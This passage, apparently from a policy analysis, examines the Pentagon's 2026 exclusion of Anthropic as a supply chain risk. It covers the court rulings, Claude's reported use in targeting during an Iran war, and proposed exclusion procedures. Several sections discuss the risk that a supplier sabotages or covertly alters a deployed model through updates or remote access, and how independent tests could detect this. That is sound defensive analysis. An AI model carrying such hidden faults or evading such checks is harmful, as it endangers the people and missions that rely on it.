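DJI did win on another point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how the company contributed to China's defense industry, and the lower court had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court sent the issue back so the judge could read the classified explanation.

The earlier cases are an even weaker guide when the supplier is American. Anthropic had clearer constitutional rights than most of these companies, which makes it easier for a judge to suspend an exclusion. Its model was also already running inside military systems, so wrongly keeping or removing it would do the military more harm.

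### The two interim orders

On March 26, 27 days after the public announcement, Judge Lin in California suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 exclusion. She treated the likely violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights as a serious harm in itself and thought the financial damage could cripple the company. Three nearly signed deals worth more than $180 million had fallen through. Anthropic's finance chief put the possible loss for 2026 at hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers read the measures.

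The government argued that the main harm it faced was that a hostile owner might sabotage a model used in national security systems. Judge Lin gave this no weight because her order did not require anyone to use Claude. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). The injunction, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), let the department do anything it could lawfully have done on February 27, including switching to another supplier. The government wanted Anthropic to post a bond in case the order forced the government to pay for unwanted AI, and Lin set the bond at $100.

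She also delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could ask a higher court to block it. The government appealed on April 2 but did not seek an emergency stay. Three weeks later it asked the Ninth Circuit to pause the appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. The government said the case overlapped with the one in Washington, which was moving quickly. That is a sensible reason, but if the government had thought the injunction was endangering soldiers, it would probably have asked for faster relief.

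On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion. The judges thought the balance of harms was enough to settle the request, so they did not decide who was likely to win. In their order, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, they described Anthropic's losses as mainly financial. They thought a hearing before the exclusion would have been valuable to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and they found that Anthropic had not shown that the government had silenced it. They noted that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected and had told employees the public saw the company as heroes. They still counted the losses as irreparable, since Anthropic could not recover the money from the government even if it won.

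The judges weighed this against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. Anthropic had ruled out uses that the department considered essential, the department relied on Anthropic for updates, and relations had become so bad that Amodei had accused officials of lying.

Suspending an exclusion does not force the department to buy anything, which weakens this reasoning. The department could have stopped using Claude in its own offices even with the exclusion suspended. The judges' point about contractors was stronger, because contractors' products could still have contained Claude.

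The judges also found it easier to call Anthropic's financial risk "relatively contained" because the exclusion before them covered only the department's work. Lin had already suspended the measures that reached civilian agencies and contractors' private business. If the D.C. Circuit had been reviewing those measures too, the financial harm would have been much larger.

The judges asked both sides to explain in their next briefs whether Anthropic could affect its models after delivery. So they let the exclusion stand before they knew whether the danger Michael had stressed most was technically possible. Courts often have to decide interim requests this way, but it makes the refusal weak evidence that the exclusion was justified.

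One lawyer wrote on the Volokh Conspiracy on April 8 that he was still trying to work out how the Washington order fitted with the California injunction. In practice, civilian agencies could go back to Claude, while the department could keep it out of defense work under Section 4713. Michael said publicly that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" for the department and its contractors, despite a ruling to the contrary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right about the Section 4713 exclusion, which Lin had no power to review.

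### Claude in the Iran war and the phase-out

The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced the exclusion, and the military kept using Claude. It did so mainly through Maven, Palantir's targeting system, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Citing the *Washington Post*, the article reports that Claude helped identify and rank targets, and that this allowed the United States to strike more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. It is hard to know how many of those strikes would have happened without Claude, but the military was clearly relying on it for work in which sabotage could have been disastrous.

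No court had ordered this. Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the transition, and no judge ruled on any part of the dispute until almost four weeks into the war.

Civilian agencies acted much faster. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and remove it as a subcontractor. The Treasury had taken Claude off its systems by the end of the first week of March, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to block access with firewalls. By the time Lin's injunction took effect on April 2, these agencies had been carrying out the president's order for about a month. The injunction allowed them to return to Anthropic, but many had already finished the removal, so it could hardly have slowed them down.

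It is less clear how far the military has gone in removing Claude. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit wrote that the department had cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and begun taking Claude out of its systems. But that summer, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government argued that Anthropic had suffered little, partly because its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the government's lawyers mostly meant civilian contracts.

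Hegseth's six months ended on August 27, the same day as Lin's final ruling. Military offices had 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended in the first days of September. Both deadlines passed before the D.C. Circuit decided whether the exclusion was lawful. If the offices kept to the schedule, they had finished removing Claude about three weeks before the D.C. Circuit ruled, and a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent the removal.

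### The government's use of Mythos

While the military was supposed to be removing Claude, other officials were trying to get Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On April 17, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. Anthropic called the discussions "productive and constructive".

According to news reports in the California record, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services weeks earlier. Lin's suspension of the president's ban explains why NASA returned.

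The National Security Agency's use is more surprising because the agency belongs to the Department of War, whose own exclusion was still in force and whose offices had orders to remove Anthropic's products from every system. Anthropic had offered national security customers free resources for securing critical software, so officials may have thought the ban on purchases did not apply. They may also have made an exception for a tool they badly wanted. Neither explanation fits well with Michael's claim that the company was an unacceptable threat.

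Still, using Mythos to search for software flaws is less risky than letting Claude help choose targets. Engineers can check each flaw the model reports and run the model on a separate network. An agency could reasonably distrust a supplier and still use its product under those conditions. But limited, closely supervised use is also a less intrusive measure, and Hegseth had said that no such measure was reasonably available.

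### Was anyone harmed?

By August the government had shown no harm from the California injunction, though during that time the Section 4713 exclusion had most of the same effects as the measures the injunction blocked. Some evidence of harm may have been classified, but judges can read such evidence in private.

The evidence that the exclusion itself damaged operations is not much better. In March, former service secretaries and retired officers told the California court that the measures would "materially detract from military readiness and operational safety". They had relevant experience, but they were making a forecast while the military could still use Claude. The technology companies complained about the cost of replacing Claude and the disruption to their own work, but did not identify a mission that had suffered.

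The six-month transition may explain why. The department had given itself that time before any judge was involved, so the military did not have to replace a targeting tool in the first week of a war.

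## What procedure would allow speed and still test the evidence?

The Department of War had six months to remove Claude, so it had time for a hearing. The case would be harder if soldiers were relying on a product that somebody may have tampered with, and the official in charge had one alarming report and no time to check it. That official should be able to exclude the supplier the same day, but somebody else should check the report soon afterwards because it may be wrong.

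### A temporary exclusion with a fixed hearing date

A procedure could let officials exclude a supplier at once, but only for a short period, such as 14 days. Before the period ends, a person who had no part in the decision would have to hear from both sides. If officials didn't hold this hearing in time, the exclusion would lapse.

FASCSA's urgent procedure already lets officials exclude a supplier immediately, but it sets no deadline for hearing the supplier, so officials lose nothing by delaying the hearing. With a fixed deadline, the exclusion would end if they missed it.

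Officials should have to send the unclassified findings with the notice, so that the supplier knows what it has to answer before the hearing. By Anthropic's account, the written determination arrived 15 days after the notice, so a hearing on the fourteenth day would have begun before the company had seen the findings against it. Sending the findings with the notice would take officials little extra time, because they already have to write them beforehand.

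The main drawback is that investigators may not have finished after two weeks. A hearing officer who has to decide anyway may clear a guilty supplier or simply trust the officials. The officer could grant one extension if officials explain what they are still checking.

Contractors would also need different instructions, because nobody should replace the model in the truck-repair program over an exclusion that may end in two weeks. The order could require the contractor to switch the program off, or to keep the installed version and refuse updates, depending on the suspected fault.

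The D.C. Circuit reads "manipulate" so broadly that a developer that trains its model to refuse tasks has little room to dispute that it meets the definition. A hearing under Section 4713 would therefore be useful mainly for testing the other two findings, that the exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The hearing officer should have to rule on both.

### An illustration with invented figures

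Whether the hearing should come before or after the exclusion depends on how likely the threat is and how much harm can occur each day. The figures below are invented for illustration.

Let p be the chance that the threat is real, and L the daily cost of leaving a real threat in place. A hearing takes place after d days. A lasting wrongful exclusion costs C, a temporary one costs c a day, and a hearing prevents a share e of the lasting wrongful exclusions. Assume that a hearing never clears a real threat. In both cases C is $1,000 million, c is $5 million, d is 14 and e is 0.5.

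| Procedure | Expected cost | Weak suspicion: p = 0.05, L = $20m | Strong suspicion: p = 0.6, L = $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion with no hearing | (1−p)C | $950m | $400m |
| Hearing first | pdL + (1−p)(1−e)C | $489m | $1,880m |
| Exclusion first, hearing after | (1−p)dc + (1−p)(1−e)C | $541.5m | $228m |

With the weak suspicion, hearing the supplier before excluding it is cheapest. Two weeks of a real threat would cost $280 million, but the chance of one is only 5 percent, so waiting costs an average of $14 million. Excluding first would almost certainly hurt an innocent supplier, at an average cost of $66.5 million. With the strong suspicion, excluding first costs less than waiting, with an average cost of $28 million compared with $1,680 million.

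The number of days does not affect which of these two options is better. Officials should exclude first if a day of waiting does more expected harm than a day of exclusion, or pL > (1−p)c. This is true once p exceeds 20 percent if L is $20 million, and once p exceeds about 2.4 percent if L is $200 million. A fairly weak suspicion can therefore justify immediately excluding a very dangerous product.

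However strong the suspicion is, it does not justify skipping the later hearing. The hearing is worth holding as long as dc is less than eC, and here dc is $70 million and eC is $500 million.

Reputational damage can change this. Suppose a public accusation drives customers away so quickly that c rises to $40 million a day. With the weak suspicion, excluding first now costs $1,007 million, more than twice as much as hearing the supplier first. With the strong suspicion, excluding first is still far better than waiting, but it costs $424 million, slightly more than an exclusion with no hearing at all. By the time of the hearing, the supplier has already lost most of what the hearing could save. (The formula exaggerates this somewhat, because it adds the interim cost to C even when the exclusion lasts.)

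Officials can keep c down by not announcing a temporary exclusion, just as they keep a normal Section 4713 notice confidential. They would still have to tell contractors about an immediate exclusion, and with hundreds of companies informed, the news would probably leak soon. Even then, news of a precautionary exclusion should do less damage than a cabinet secretary's post accusing the company of betrayal.

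The assumption that a hearing never clears a real threat is optimistic. If hearings cleared one real threat in ten, the expected cost under the strong suspicion would rise by $12 million for every day the mistake went unnoticed. That would cancel the advantage over having no hearing in about two weeks, whereas under the weak suspicion it would take more than twelve years. So when a product could do great harm, somebody should keep monitoring it even after a hearing has cleared its supplier.

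The model is also only as reliable as the estimate of p, and an official who already wants to exclude a supplier can easily persuade himself that p is 0.6.

### How Britain debars a supplier

Britain doesn't leave that estimate entirely to the buyer. Under the Procurement Act 2023, a public body that wants to reject a supplier as a security threat, or end its contract on that ground, has to refer the case to a separate National Security Unit for Procurement. According to the law firm Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a nutshell*, the body can go ahead only with the agreement of a minister in the Cabinet Office, the department at the center of the British government.

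After an investigation, a minister can also put the supplier on a debarment list, which public bodies covered by the Act must follow. The supplier receives notice before the listing and can ask a court to suspend it (Moody, 2025, *Procurement Act 2023 the new Debarment Regime*). A security listing therefore cannot take effect on the day of the first report. In an emergency, it would be faster for the buyer to drop the supplier from its own contract, with the minister's agreement.

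The supplier has 30 days to appeal. The court can set the decision aside only if the minister made a "material mistake of law", according to the Welsh Government's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance debarment* (2025). This review is narrower than under Section 4713, which also requires the D.C. Circuit to consider whether substantial evidence supports the exclusion. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because English courts have long treated a finding unsupported by any evidence as an error of law. But a supplier excluded on weak evidence would probably have a better chance of overturning the decision under Section 4713.

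A supplier that wins its challenge can recover what it spent on bids it lost because of the mistake, but it gets no damages for the lost contracts. Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* concludes that suppliers should act during the standstill period, before the listing takes effect. The firm also warns that ministers have very wide discretion to debar suppliers on "potentially tenuous grounds".

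Part of that discretion is deliberate. The Act leaves national security undefined to keep this ground for debarment flexible, according to the UK Government's *Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026). A British judge would therefore lack a definition like the one Judge Lin applied in Anthropic's case. Britain gives suppliers a better procedure than Section 3252 does, but its rule about who may be debarred is vaguer.

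These rules took effect only on February 24, 2025, and the list was to stay empty until a minister had investigated a supplier and decided to add it, according to the UK Government's *The National Security Unit for Procurement*. The rules are too new to show how ministers would treat a developer they were in a dispute with.

### A separate assessor, and evidence the supplier cannot see

A separate assessor would have prevented one weakness in the Anthropic case, where Michael judged the risk while negotiating the contract. Appointing one would cause some delay and some loss of knowledge, since the negotiator may understand the model and the company better than anyone else in the department. The assessor could interview the negotiator and still write the assessment alone.

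An assessment is less likely to be independent when the president has already announced the result, as Trump had, because an official who found no risk would be contradicting him. Requiring the assessment to go into the administrative record, whatever it concluded, would help. Officials could still overrule it, but they would have to explain why to a judge.

A state government can also provide a second opinion. Newsday reports that soon after Lin's March injunction, Governor Newsom signed an order under which California reviews a federal supply chain designation and makes its own decision about doing business with the company. This protects a supplier's other customers from a federal mistake. But a state may not see the classified evidence, so it could keep buying a dangerous product.

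If only the judge can read secret evidence, the source is protected, but the supplier cannot correct a mistake in it. The UK Government's *Guidance Debarment* describes a similar closed procedure for debarment cases, in which the supplier and its lawyers leave the courtroom while the court hears the sensitive material. The government expects to use it only in very limited circumstances.

British closed hearings normally include a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret material and argues the absent party's side. In the earlier example of an engineer suspected of taking foreign orders, the advocate could ask how the informant knew and when the report was written. But the advocate generally cannot discuss the secret material with the company, and so might never learn that the engineer left a year ago. Officials could reduce this problem by giving the company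 a summary that protects the informant, for example by asking who worked on the last update and when.

### What a technical test could settle

Some accusations against an AI developer are easy to test. An engineer who inspects the network can usually find out within days whether the developer can reach an installed model. If the department had asked for this inspection in February, Michael might never have claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation.

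Claims about updates take longer to test. Testers could give the old and new versions the same few thousand realistic tasks and study every difference. A failed test would be good evidence for an exclusion. A clean result would lower the estimated probability of a fault, but not to zero, because testers could miss a rare one.

The testers should not work for the developer, a competitor or the office negotiating the contract. That leaves a fairly small group, especially for classified work, and the developer would have to trust them with a very valuable model. The government should choose and clear these people before a dispute, since it could hardly do so within the 14 days.

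### Exclusions that cover less and expire

A temporary exclusion should normally cover only the systems where the suspected fault could do harm. According to Moody, British ministers can bar a supplier from certain categories of contract on security grounds and leave it free to compete for the rest. Section 4713 allows something similar.

If officials distrusted a model's advice on choosing targets, they could remove it from weapons and command systems but leave it in a truck-repair program. The supplier would lose less than under a full ban, and the military would have fewer systems to replace. But officials might draw the line in the wrong place. A model that reads repair records may reveal which units are ready to fight, so a spy might find the truck program more useful than the Army expects. A narrow exclusion therefore suits a fault that officials understand. If they suspect that someone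 at the developer is working for an enemy, they should start with a broad exclusion and narrow it as they learn more.

Even a well-founded exclusion can become outdated if the developer replaces the model or dismisses the person responsible. Moody notes that each entry on Britain's debarment list must give the date on which the minister expects the ground for exclusion to end. Ministers must also keep the list under review. A supplier can ask to come off the list at any time, but the minister has to consider the request only if there is significant new information or a material change of circumstances.

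Automatic expiry would go further. An exclusion could end after a year unless officials renewed it on fresh evidence. The department could not then keep Claude out in 2027 merely by pointing to Michael's four pages about the Claude of early 2026. However, a patient saboteur could wait out the exclusion, and busy officials might copy the old findings. Requiring the separate assessor to sign each renewal would make copying harder. The exclusion could continue for a few weeks while a serious reassessment was under way.

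### Contracts that guarantee continuity

If the danger is that a supplier will withdraw its model, a contract can address most of that risk in advance. The Army could require the developer of the truck-repair model to keep a fixed version in service for a year and to give six months' notice before ending support.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, as OpenAI's does, a court could not enforce such a promise in time to save a mission. For the most sensitive uses, the government would need its own copy of the model or a second supplier.

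A frozen version may also contain security holes that a newer one has fixed, and the developer will charge for maintaining it. The government should use the frozen version only as long as it needs to test an update or change suppliers.

The military has a similar problem with machines it cannot repair without the manufacturer. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress have proposed right-to-repair rules for defense contracts, but that the Senate's version does not address how the rights pass down to commercial suppliers or subcontractors. Continuity terms for AI would have the same gap unless they bound both the contractor and the developer whose AI the contractor's product uses.

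These terms would not have stopped deliberate sabotage or removed Anthropic's two restrictions. But the department could have kept negotiating over the restrictions, or looked for another supplier, without worrying that it might lose access to the model first.

### What Congress has proposed

The main bill on these subjects is the annual defense authorization act for 2027. The leaders of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, released drafts in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Their committee approved the House bill 44 to 12, and the Senate committee approved its own 18 to 9, MeriTalk reports. In July a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed, with 50 for and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version,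 but the Senate's version was still the one its committee had approved (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A new text Rogers prepared, dated December 8, appears to be the compromise between the chambers.

The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on regional test hubs, which also appeared in the House draft. Under the draft, the Pentagon would list test facilities across the country, including private and university ones, that could examine weapons and "innovative technologies". It could also set up regional hubs but would not have to. These facilities could test a disputed model independently, but only if officials chose to send it to them.

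The same draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a program to report and fix AI incidents and require rules for the "rapid revalidation" of AI systems that influence the use of force. Both provisions address the worry about updates, because they would give the military a record of earlier faults and a routine for checking a changed system. Another section would speed up the approval of new models, which would leave testers less time.

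The Senate bill, which Roger Wicker reported in June, deals more directly with the exclusion. One section has the same title as Section 3252, which suggests that the committee wanted to change that statute. Other sections would create a Supply Chain Risk Management Integration Cell in the Pentagon and add alternative models to the Pentagon's generative AI platform, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). More models on the platform would make any one developer's withdrawal less serious. The final act may keep only some of the committee's proposals.

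A separate bipartisan Senate bill would direct the secretary to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The Senate committee's bill has a section on the same subject that concerns insider threats. Reports from contractors could give officials evidence about a developer before a dispute starts. But a company that fears exclusion may report as little as it can. Officials would probably get more information if an honest report could not by itself be a ground for exclusion.

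Two other proposals dealt with the motive for an exclusion and the limits on military AI. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act that would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies for refusing certain dangerous uses of their technology. It failed in committee, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). The amendment would have given Anthropic a clear claim, but courts would still have had to decide whether officials had acted on the refusal or on a real security concern, the same question that divided the two courts.

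Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat, began drafting limits on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance that might be added to the defense bill, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). If Congress enacted limits like Anthropic's, an any-lawful-use clause would automatically include them, which would end that particular dispute.

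S. 3158, a bill introduced in November 2025, would go in the opposite direction by exempting the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies from the Administrative Procedure Act, according to Congress Docket's *National Defense Supply Chain Integrity Act of 2025* (2025). The tracker records no action since the bill was referred to committee. Companies such as Xiaomi and WuXi AppTec would lose their best argument, that the evidence against them was too weak. Hesai's complaint about notice would probably survive because it rested on the Constitution. The Pentagon would still have to hear some companies before listing them, but judges would have much less power to review whether it had considered what they said.
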